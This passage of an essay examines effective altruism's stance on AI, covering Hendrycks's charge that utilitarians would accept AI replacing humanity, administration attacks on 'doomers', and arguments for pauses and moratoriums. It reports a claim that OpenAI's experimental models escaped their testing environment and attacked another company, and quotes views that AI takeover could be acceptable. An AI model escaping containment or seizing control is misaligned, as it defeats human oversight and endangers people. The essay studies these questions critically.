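Hendrycks lists personal ties to connect the view with the movement. Dario Amodei shared a house with Karnofsky in 2016. Amanda Askell, who heads the personality alignment team at Anthropic, was once married to MacAskill. Hendrycks also says that effective altruists have preferred to hire fellow utilitarians, and that they now hold the main leadership positions in alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind. If so, people from the movement have a lot of influence over AI, but it doesn't follow that any of them would trade humanity for happy machines. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

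The most relevant statements Hendrycks quotes come from Forethought, a think tank, rather than from an AI company. Matthew Adelstein, who has worked there, argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover." Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI control with control by a single human, not with democracy. Adelstein's proposal is more radical, but it is about who should govern, and people could still live in a world governed by AIs.

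Hendrycks may also have an interest in the matter. Time reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid him a salary of $1 a year and that he held no equity in it, to avoid conflicts of interest. He writes in his essay that Anthropic, an xAI competitor, has the strongest concentration of utilitarians.

### Two kinds of successionist

In a 2024 post, Critch used "successionism" to mean accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Torres quotes Vox's definition of successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct as a result.

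Hendrycks divides successionists into utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, and accelerationists, who want as much intelligence, complexity and energy use as possible. He counts Rich Sutton, a machine learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, among the accelerationists. Asked about AI causing human extinction, Sutton said that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page similarly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

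Hendrycks thinks the utilitarians are a greater threat than the accelerationists, because Critch estimates that they are twice as common and because their theory sounds kind. A utilitarian can talk about compassion for all sentient beings without alarming anyone, while an accelerationist who says that the strong should replace the weak repels most people. Michael Druggan, who expressed such opinions on X while working at xAI, announced soon afterwards that he had lost his job over his posts.

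That may be true, but the essay has much stronger evidence about the accelerationists. Sutton said outright that human extinction could be acceptable. Hendrycks mostly infers what the utilitarians at AI companies would do from the theory he thinks they hold.

### From the total view to replacement

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, June 2026) compares a billion humans living joyful lives with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each human life holds 100 units of wellbeing and each AI life holds 0.01, the humans have 100 billion units in total and the AIs have a trillion. On the total view, the world of AIs is better. The real numbers could be far more lopsided. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites longtermists' estimates that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people.

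This is a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion". It only ranks two worlds, and someone who accepts the ranking would need several other beliefs to want to replace anyone.

The argument for trading humanity for happy machines assumes that AIs have experiences and that their lives would be good. Hendrycks says that models behave as if they feel pain and pleasure, but that there is no conclusive proof that they do. If they feel nothing, a galaxy full of them holds no more wellbeing than an empty one. If they do have experiences, a hundred trillion lives slightly worse than nothing would be a catastrophe on the total view, so the large numbers would make a mistake about the quality of those lives extremely harmful.

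A successionist must also believe that the AIs that replace us will be happy. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a September 2026 discussion of the essay on the EA Forum, the movement's main website, one commenter argued that successionism is therefore a bad reason to build superintelligence. People would have to solve alignment before they could fill the universe with flourishing AIs, because a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's wellbeing. Another commenter replied that a misaligned AI might still be very good at maximising its own wellbeing. That is possible, but it would be luck. A utilitarian has more reason than most people to fear an AI that kills everyone and then fills the universe with things that feel nothing.

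Humans and AIs could also flourish together, as in Bostrom and Shulman's compromise. A person can also accept the total view as a ranking of outcomes and still deny that anyone may kill or disempower people to reach the best one. Doing so might violate their rights, or people who already exist may have a stronger claim than people who could exist. Even Matthew Barnett, who argues that a consistent utilitarian has no inherent preference for a human future over an AI one, thinks extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

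Hendrycks can answer that a utilitarian doesn't need to be sure of any of this to gamble on it. If an AI-run cosmos could hold a thousand times as much wellbeing as a human-run one, a 1 per cent chance of the first has ten times the expected wellbeing of a guarantee of the second. But the factor of a thousand assumes that humans who stayed in charge would never create happy digital minds themselves. If they might, most of the reason for the gamble disappears. Hendrycks should therefore worry about the people who are confident both that AIs can be happy and that humans would wrongly prevent it.

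For such people the essay supports half of reading 3, the willingness to accept a high risk of disaster, but not the other half, that humanity should build superintelligence soon. The lock-in scenario begins after powerful AIs exist, and nothing in it favours building them this decade rather than in two hundred years. The essay doesn't establish reading 4 either, because a total utilitarian would refuse to build a superintelligence that was likely to be miserable or to feel nothing. However, most people would take "at all costs" to include human extinction, which a strict total utilitarian could be willing to accept.

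### What effective altruists say about it

The person who started the EA Forum discussion had earlier complained about unfair stereotypes of effective altruists, but recommended Hendrycks's essay as a fair one. When others objected, the poster said they disagreed with its conclusions and its negativity about utilitarianism, but that "some EA's do think like that sometimes". The poster wanted the movement to have a good answer ready.

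One commenter thought the essay gives the impression that effective altruists are generally content for humans to go extinct if happy AIs replace them. In this commenter's experience, the movement is very concerned about extinction, "almost obsessively so". The same commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes where it leads, when slave owners would have disliked where it led too. The complaint is fair, because the essay spends little time on whether impartiality is a good principle.

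The reply about extinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because some longtermists use "human" very broadly. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves count as human any descendants of comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". By these definitions, AIs could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Hendrycks adds that Bostrom's institute sometimes used a separate term, "hx-risk", for threats to humans specifically. So an effective altruist who says that preventing extinction is the top priority may not mean the extinction of our species. However, an AI without moral status would not count as human under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, and Torres notes that even then one could still call the death of eight billion people a horrible catastrophe.

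Of the writers in or near the movement whom Hendrycks quotes, Adelstein comes closest to endorsing a handover. Others have rejected successionism by name. Critch, who says he shares some values with effective altruists but has had little to do with their community for years, calls one form of successionism "unnecessarily disloyal to humanity". He complains that the effective altruism movement doesn't take seriously enough the danger that people will gradually give up the economy to machines. Williams goes further and thinks the movement is too open to a handover.

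The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous" and tries to explain why they spread. Most people who work on making AI more capable have heard the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that AIs *should* replace humanity removes the conflict. If Kulveit is right, some people take the job first and adopt the philosophy afterwards, so keeping utilitarians out of AI companies would help less than Hendrycks hopes. One commenter objected that a similar post could be written about the psychology of AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments.

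Kulveit offers some answers in an appendix. The most useful is that successionists tend to defend the modest claim that some kind of handover might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the handover we are likely to get would be good. A wiser humanity might choose to hand over after long reflection, which would be very different from companies doing it by accident in a race. Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mostly need force or trickery to get their way.

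### Hendrycks's alternative

Hendrycks proposes replacing impartiality with a theory he calls eigenism, from the German *eigen*, "own". An eigenist multiplies each being's wellbeing by its "connectedness" to the eigenist and adds up the results. Connectedness is the share of a person's identity (memories, values, relationships) that another being carries. When many beings carry the same piece of information, its weight is divided among them, so a private memory counts for much more than a common language. An egoist assigns a connectedness of 1 to themselves and 0 to everyone else, while a utilitarian assigns everyone the same value.

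The splitting is supposed to prevent replacement. Suppose a community of *N* people with high wellbeing adds *M* strangers with low wellbeing, and *G* is the fraction of the community's identity that the strangers share. The strangers take over some of the credit for that fraction, so the community's total changes by roughly

*M*/(*N* + *M*) × *G* × (low wellbeing − high wellbeing).

This is always negative, and the first term never exceeds 1, no matter how large *M* becomes. A hundred trillion barely happy AIs would therefore make things worse.

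But the result depends on the newcomers being less happy than the community, whereas *Suicidal Compassion* is mainly about AIs that are far happier. For those AIs, the term in brackets is positive. If they replaced the community entirely, the community's total would change from the humans' wellbeing to *G* times the AIs' wellbeing. With *G* at 1 per cent, replacement would be an improvement once the AIs were more than a hundred times as happy as people. The eigenism paper gives an example of an AI whose euphoria is thousands of times more intense than anything humans can feel. Hendrycks says such a being has no connection to the community, but an AI trained on human writing would surely share something with it.

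Adelstein, whom Hendrycks criticises, attacks Hendrycks' theory, eigenism, in his blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He notes that in a world where everyone is extremely miserable, eigenism makes it good to create many more people who are slightly less miserable. The formula does imply this, because the new people's wellbeing minus the existing people's is positive. He also objects to caring about similarity for its own sake. Hendrycks writes that characteristics such as race provide "negligible reasons" for concern, and Adelstein answers that they should provide none.

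The paper's estimates of connectedness caused the most trouble. Hendrycks calls them illustrative and says some of the inputs are informed guesses. The estimates give a typical person's own wellbeing more than a hundred times the weight of all 7.8 billion foreign strangers combined. A commenter on the EA Forum noticed that the family dog gets about three quarters as much weight as all those strangers together, and called this "actually repugnant". The theory is meant to stop people from putting machines before humanity, but the estimates also give a close AI companion, if it is sentient, about fourteen times the strangers' combined weight.

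## The critics who say effective altruists want to stop AI

Within a week of Hendrycks's essay, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruists for nearly the opposite reason. Officials and their allies in the technology industry said that the movement spreads panic about AI to slow its development, and that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States.

### The September 2026 statements

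Jacob Coxon set off the dispute by resigning from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing pretraining, the work that makes large models capable. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his parting note, in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "this is not a marketing stunt."

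*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers who can see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

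On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. President Trump responded on Monday with six social media posts. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called the fear that AI will destroy the world a hoax, denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

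The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The department's post came from the account of its chief technology officer, a role Michael also holds, so the two statements may represent one official's opinion.

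Nolan and Forlini quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alongside these September remarks, but his words come from a different dispute. In February, Anthropic refused to compromise on how the military could use its technology, and Trump announced he would shut the company out of the federal government, as Ma (2026) reported. An EA Forum post, *Department of War*, reproduces Hegseth's statement, in which he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism in order "to seize veto power" over military operations. He was complaining about who decides how the military uses AI, not accusing anyone of trying to stop it.

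In the week of 21 September, a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo said effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called the Amodeis' personal ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei had already said of the "effective altruist" label, "I don't identify with that terminology."

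The administration had reasons to discredit the warnings whether or not they were true. Nolan and Forlini mention that it feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown could sink a stock market lifted by AI shares. Midterm elections were also weeks away, and Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil. The hostility still left room for cooperation. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026), a transcript from 29 September, lists Amodei among the people who spoke alongside the president.

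### Sankar's vanguard

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence and data company Palantir, offers a theory to support the accusation in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay in The Free Press (Sankar, 2026). He starts with effective altruists' impartiality, arguing that people who rank all needs by one calculus end up asking why a single country or species should come first. He says that effective altruists' ideas and money run through both the institutions that want to build AI and those that want to govern it, and that these institutions agree on only one thing about the future, "that you should not be in control of it."

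Sankar compares effective altruists to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into humanity's future and the right to make others comply. He warns readers that effective altruists want to restrict their access to the century's most important technology. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sankar also cites Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning that talk of protecting humanity can hide self-interest.

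The comparison with Lenin doesn't fit people who want nobody to build superintelligence, because a vanguard takes power to build the future itself. Sankar's description fits someone who wants AI built under the supervision of a chosen few, and he says himself that EA money is behind some of the builders. The comparison also needs evidence of force, but asking Congress for a law, even a very restrictive one, leaves the decision with elected politicians.

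Palantir builds products on other companies' models, so Sankar has a business interest in the access he is defending. But he also has a reason not to antagonise Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* that Palantir was still working with the company weeks after the essay appeared.

### The charge of a manufactured panic

David Sacks, a technology investor who spent a year as Trump's AI czar, argues that public distrust of AI is manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), his evidence comes from the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or even moratoriums on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in or near effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.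 Sacks calls the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

After Coxon resigned, Sacks's podcast "All-In" devoted much of its next episode to portraying the reaction as an orchestrated campaign, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, similarly alleged a "premeditated effort" through political action committees, charities, research nonprofits and advocacy groups to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

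The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an earlier form of the accusation in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He listed "existential risk" among the slogans of what he considered a decades-long campaign to demoralise people about technology. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he now sits on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group critical of AI companies, replies to the critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he thinks the backlash has backers with just as much at stake. Sacks is a good example. Basu reports that he has endorsed an operation worth more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda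 in the midterms and punish candidates who favour tougher regulation.

But knowing who paid for a message doesn't explain why people believe it. The public had other reasons to worry in September 2026. OpenAI had reported that its experimental models broke out of their testing environment and attacked another company, and many Americans objected to data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and they think hostility to AI grew after the administration began its attacks. Coxon's account also doesn't fit well with the claim that people were paid to raise alarm, since he said he quit before his equity vested.

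### A few careful hands

Some critics make a narrower charge, that effective altruists want a small group of trusted people to control how AI is built and used. Sankar's essay and Hegseth's statement mostly argue this. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* generalises from the February dispute to argue that effective altruists believe they can calculate the correct moral position, and that some of them think this entitles them to override constitutional processes. Its evidence is Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. The refusal did give a private company some influence over the military, but only over how the military used that company's product, and the government could buy from someone else.

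Sacks says the motive is profit. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules written to suit themselves, such as rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That would explain why an AI company would ask to be regulated, which puzzled Trump. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post in which the president asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But Trump and Sacks can't both be right about the same rules, since rules that bankrupted Anthropic wouldn't protect it from competition.

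The capture theory also has supporters outside Trump's circle. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reports an unnamed "surveillance state insider" as claiming that investors spread panic to keep AI development in the "safe hands" of large companies. According to the insider, investors had realised that anyone with enough computing power can build AI and that computing power keeps getting cheaper. This is weak evidence because it is one anonymous person's guess about other people's motives. A better test is whom a proposed rule would bind. Requiring every developer to have a licence would protect the large companies, while limiting only the largest training runs would restrain them and leave small firms alone.

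The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to proposals to place outside safety evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Its main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It complains that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the US government. Neither fact shows that METR's tests are biased. The worry that the field is small and closed has more substance, because people do move between the companies and the evaluators. Kanchwala reports that Josh Engels, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, had recently left to join METR.

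The strongest evidence for the narrower charge may be money the movement has not yet spent. Pirate Wires (2026) noted in August that over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement asking the White House to slow their companies down, and that many of them would soon be very rich. It expected stock market listings to release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. A small group could then profit from AI while funding much of the public debate about how to govern it, which would give them a lot of influence, however good their intentions.

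The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, exaggerates when it says that Anthropic's founders have pledged $40 billion "in their fight to manipulate American public opinion". It is treating money pledged to philanthropy as a propaganda budget. The group also says that 99.8 per cent of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees went to Democrats, which is good evidence of their party loyalties but little evidence of what they want to do with AI.

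Other writers object to the movement's authority for nonpartisan reasons. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a world that ignores aviation experts and pays recent graduates to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke is about expertise, and it implies that ordinary, well-documented dangers are neglected. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a blogger with many friends among the rationalists, used to regard them as harmless but now thinks they have become "too big and consequential to safely ignore."

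### How the two accusations fit together

A person can't want superintelligence built whatever the danger and also want it stopped, yet critics who make these two accusations often name the same people. All three donors whom Gebru criticises for funding Anthropic are on Weiss-Blatt's list of people who fund groups that want AI companies restrained.

The narrower charge would explain both kinds of spending, since someone who wants careful people in control might back the lab they trust and pay for rules to restrain the rest. But the belief that advanced AI is inevitable would explain both too, since it could lead donors to fund anything that seemed likely to make AI less dangerous. We can't tell which explanation is right from the grants and investments alone.

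Coxon's resignation also supports both sides. Sankar opened his essay with it as an example of the panic he blames on effective altruism. But Coxon complained that Anthropic, a company with deep roots in the movement, was racing towards superintelligence, which is what Gebru and Torres have been saying. The White House memo makes both accusations. It blames effective altruists for AI doom and accuses them of putting "possible machine minds over Americans", which resembles Hendrycks's charge.

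Critics can also describe the same position in opposite ways. Washington would call Yudkowsky and Soares doomers, but Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* says they want to build superintelligence "as quickly as possible" and merely think we aren't ready yet. This is misleading, because they want governments to stop the race.

The narrower charge fits readings 1 and 2 of the claim, because people who think humanity needs superintelligence eventually may care a lot about who builds it. It can even fit reading 3, if they conclude that their own lab must race to stay ahead of less careful ones. It fits reading 4 badly, because someone who thought nothing could outweigh building superintelligence would have little reason to restrain any competent builder.

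A divided movement can give grounds for attacks from both directions, so such attacks don't show that effective altruism holds a sensible position in the middle. If a tenth of its members wanted AI built faster and a third wanted it banned, each set of critics could fill an article with real quotations and still be wrong about the movement as a whole. EA donors fund groups to campaign for moratoriums, which is a counterexample to any claim that effective altruists *in general* want superintelligence at all costs. But most members could want the companies to slow down and still be too close to those companies to make it happen, as Williams fears.

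## Effective altruists who want AI slowed, paused or banned

Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He did not always support efforts to slow technology down, and others in and around the movement have also become more supportive of them since about 2022.

### Ord's precipice

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. His estimate for pandemics was 1 in 30, and for climate change and nuclear war 1 in 1,000 each. All these numbers are rounded best guesses. Ord started from AI experts' view that machines had about an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task this century, so his 1 in 10 implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if they do. In *The Precipice Revisited* (Ord, 2024), a talk at an EA conference, he said the overall picture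 was mixed, because racing between AI companies had made things worse and new interest from governments had made them better.

The book also proposes that humanity proceed in three phases, according to *What is existential security?*, an EA Forum post that quotes the book at length. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk "is low and stays low". It should then hold a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future would be best, before taking steps it can't undo. It should try to achieve its potential only after that reflection.

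Keeping the risk low enough for humanity to survive indefinitely means continuing to reduce it. At a steady risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9 to 0.81 and so on, the chance of surviving every century would be above 90 per cent. Someone with this plan has little reason to rush into building superintelligence, which could be the least reversible step of all.

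Yet in 2020 Ord did not conclude that anyone should try to stop AI. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the precipice was a narrow ledge humanity had to walk along, not a cliff to pull back from. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said it was extremely difficult for humanity to go slow on technology and added, "I don't recommend that we try." He argued that if one country held back, others might run ahead, and that the few people who cared about the long-term future would waste their energy by pushing for a slowdown and annoy the people they needed to persuade.

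By July 2026, Toby Ord was recommending a moratorium. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview, he prefers this to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He hasn't decided where to draw the line, which could be a ceiling on what AI systems can do, a limit on how much they improve each year, or a cap on the computing power used for AI that does AI research.

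Ord thinks humanity would need to establish that building superintelligence is safe and legitimate, and has done neither. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He also thinks it would be very hard to defend building superintelligence unless at least half of the world's people wanted it.

The change is partly because the 2020 remark was about technology in general. But the worry that other countries will get ahead applies to superintelligence too, and Ord is now more hopeful on that point. He expects the danger to become visible as AI systems improve, so that American and Chinese leaders who fear for their own families won't need a philosophical argument to take it seriously. This assumes that AI progresses gradually enough to give them a warning.

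### Grace and the logic of racing

In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction had mostly "dismissed and ignored" the idea of slowing AI down. She said she saw the AI safety community through a "one-person window". She also posted the essay on the EA Forum, but she doesn't say in it whether she considers herself an effective altruist, so she counts here as an associate.

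Grace's account partly supports the movement's critics. She recalls people who were willing to spend fifteen years designing a godlike, perfectly good machine but thought it delusional to ask others not to build a dangerous one. She wanted them to be equally ambitious about both.

Many of them believed somebody would build the technology anyway, the same fatalism that turned Torres into an enthusiast. Grace answers with a list of valuable technologies that people have held back. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Human cloning could make a country more competitive, but almost nobody pursues it, even without an explicit treaty. These examples show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence that governments would hold back a technology they expect to win wars,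 and superintelligence may be one.

Grace then asks whether AI is really an arms race. In her simplest model, two sides each have ten units of wealth, and building weapons costs one unit. A side that builds alone takes everything the other has, so each does better by building whatever the other does. She then adds a 50 per cent chance that any building destroys both sides. The average results for one side, which she calls "you", are:

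| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

The best move is now to copy the other side. If both sides hold back, neither has a reason to start.

With these payoffs, building is always better when the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and holding back is always better when it is above 90 per cent. Grace admits that the numbers are invented and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building. Treating extinction as worse would lower the 45 per cent threshold but not the 90 per cent one, because in this model a rival that builds already exposes everyone to the danger, and joining in doesn't increase it.

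Grace also tried a more detailed model, with only a 7 per cent chance of doom and a rival that spends nothing on safety. The best policy was still to put everything into safety research, because the rival could use half the benefit of that research. This generously assumes that a reckless rival would adopt the other side's safety work. The models show that racing isn't obviously sensible, which is all Grace claims. Her "tentative guess" was that AI should be slowed in the near term.

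### Elmore and the 2023 debate

Three months later, an open letter called on AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. 30,000 people signed it, according to *Debate series* (West, 2023), an EA Forum announcement. In the announcement, Ben West, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, invited people to debate a pause on the forum that September.

Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023), a reading of the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, reports that everyone in the debate over a pause thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. They came closest to agreeing that a successful pause would require governments to ban "frontier" models, such as those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4, while leaving smaller ones alone.

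David Manheim opened the debate by describing how a pause might work. He wanted an agreement among countries and international companies. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that the world needed to pause large training runs and could not delay. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would probably backfire.

In a post titled *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, Holly Elmore supported an indefinite global pause. She thought AI safety had relied too heavily on quiet influence inside companies and governments, and that public pressure could complement it. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the post with 263 points from readers.

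She had already called a protest against Meta in San Francisco for 29 September, and another followed on 21 October as part of an international day of action. By November 2024 she was the founder and executive director of PauseAI US and was asking EA Forum users to support it in their annual donation vote, according to the forum's *AI moratorium* index of posts.

Elmore has long been involved in effective altruism. She organised a student group at Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare before turning to AI. Her name on the forum includes a pause sign and the orange diamond that members use to show they have taken the Giving What We Can pledge. But some members regard PauseAI as a fringe group and dislike how she argues, and she has been willing to fall out with them and with EA funders. Her example is good evidence that a committed effective altruist can want AI stopped, but we can't infer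 much from it about how many do.

In 2024 Elmore also wrote a post titled *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*. Hendrycks fears that people who care about machine minds will be tempted to give them control of the future. Elmore cares about machine minds too, but wants a pause because companies that don't know whether their systems can suffer could create suffering on an enormous scale.

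### What a pause could make worse

Belrose took the problem of alignment seriously but objected to a pause. She expected any realistic pause to leave some countries out, so that research would move to places with looser rules. Safety researchers would also have no new models to learn from. Alexander had earlier raised a similar worry. As Grace summarises it, AI safety campaigners have most influence in the United States and over the most careful companies, so those are the developers they would slow down.

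One reply is that a careful developer winning the race won't save anyone if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Grace also complains that people assume they can influence only one country. If China is the only reason America won't accept limits, then China is in an excellent position to propose them. Neither reply justifies a pause that binds one country alone, which is why Manheim and Bensinger wanted an international one.

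An international pause needs some way of catching cheats. Ord thinks people give up on finding one too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. He recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union needed to prove to each other that they were giving up nuclear bombers. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Rival powers might similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips, or use chips that report their location.

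However, chips are much easier to hide than bombers, and Ord admits that nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Charlie Guthmann raised another objection in a February 2026 forum post, *Moratoriums Only Freeze Half the Stack*: a limit on chips would leave people free to find better algorithms. If those algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware, a fixed cap on computing power would get weaker every year, and governments would have to keep lowering it.

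A successful pause carries a risk that people in the field call an "overhang". Suppose a treaty stops large training runs for five years while factories go on making chips. When the treaty ends, companies could use all the new hardware at once to train a far more capable system, without first building the intermediate models that might have revealed what was going wrong. Ord accepts that a moratorium could let computing power accumulate and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race.

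But he thinks it could also discourage investors from buying hardware they might never be allowed to use. Governments could extend the restrictions to the handful of companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. The speed limit he has considered would deal with the leap more directly, because it would require developers to improve their systems gradually once they resumed.

Some people who favour slowing AI would rather pause later, when safety researchers could study systems that are nearly dangerous. Grace calls this plausible and says she knows of no decisive analysis. In a July 2026 forum post, Michael Dickens argued that pausing at human level would be harder than pausing as soon as possible. Advocates of a later pause also have to notice the right moment, and companies would have more money at stake by then.

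A pause might also never end. This risk deserves more attention than Grace gives it, particularly from anyone who holds reading 2 and counts "never" as a catastrophe. She finds the fear so wild that she suspects she is missing something. In the comparison of building now with building later, a moratorium that continues by default gives researchers more time to improve the odds of success, but it also increases *r*, the chance that the delay becomes permanent. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a 2024 forum post, treats a long-term moratorium as a separate proposal from slowing AI for this kind of reason, and calls it "incredibly ambitious". Ord told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail could overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way, though he evidently considers that the smaller risk.

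### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They come from the rationalist community, and people disagree about whether they belong to effective altruism. Torres and Gebru group the two communities together, and the communities have shared members and donors for years. But Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence long before effective altruism had a name, and neither his institute nor his conclusions depend on it. He and Soares are best treated as associates of effective altruism.

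They are also far more pessimistic than Ord. Bensinger and colleagues, setting out MIRI's reasoning, argue that nothing suggests AI will stop improving at the human level. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human, and transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. In their view, a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and today's methods would very likely give it the wrong ones. It would then be lethal to everyone, no matter who had built it.

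In Grace's model, that puts Yudkowsky and Soares above the 90 per cent threshold, beyond which a rival's decision to build superintelligence is no reason to build it too. It also explains why a halt in one country wouldn't satisfy them. MIRI's researchers have in mind an international agreement that could delay superintelligence for decades.

Yet they do want superintelligence eventually. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, they write that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They think rushing ahead would kill everyone, and the alternative is to take the time to build superintelligence properly.

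They apply this even to people who are dying now and might hope for a cure. A rogue superintelligence would kill those people too, whereas gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI don't carry that danger. They add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to risk their families' lives for a cure.

This answer depends on their belief that disaster is nearly certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can't say that rushing would kill everyone, and has to weigh the lives lost because of a delay against the lives it would probably save. Ord's case for a moratorium holds at much lower probabilities, because he objects to imposing even a small chance of extinction on billions of people who haven't agreed to it.

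### Later, with conditions

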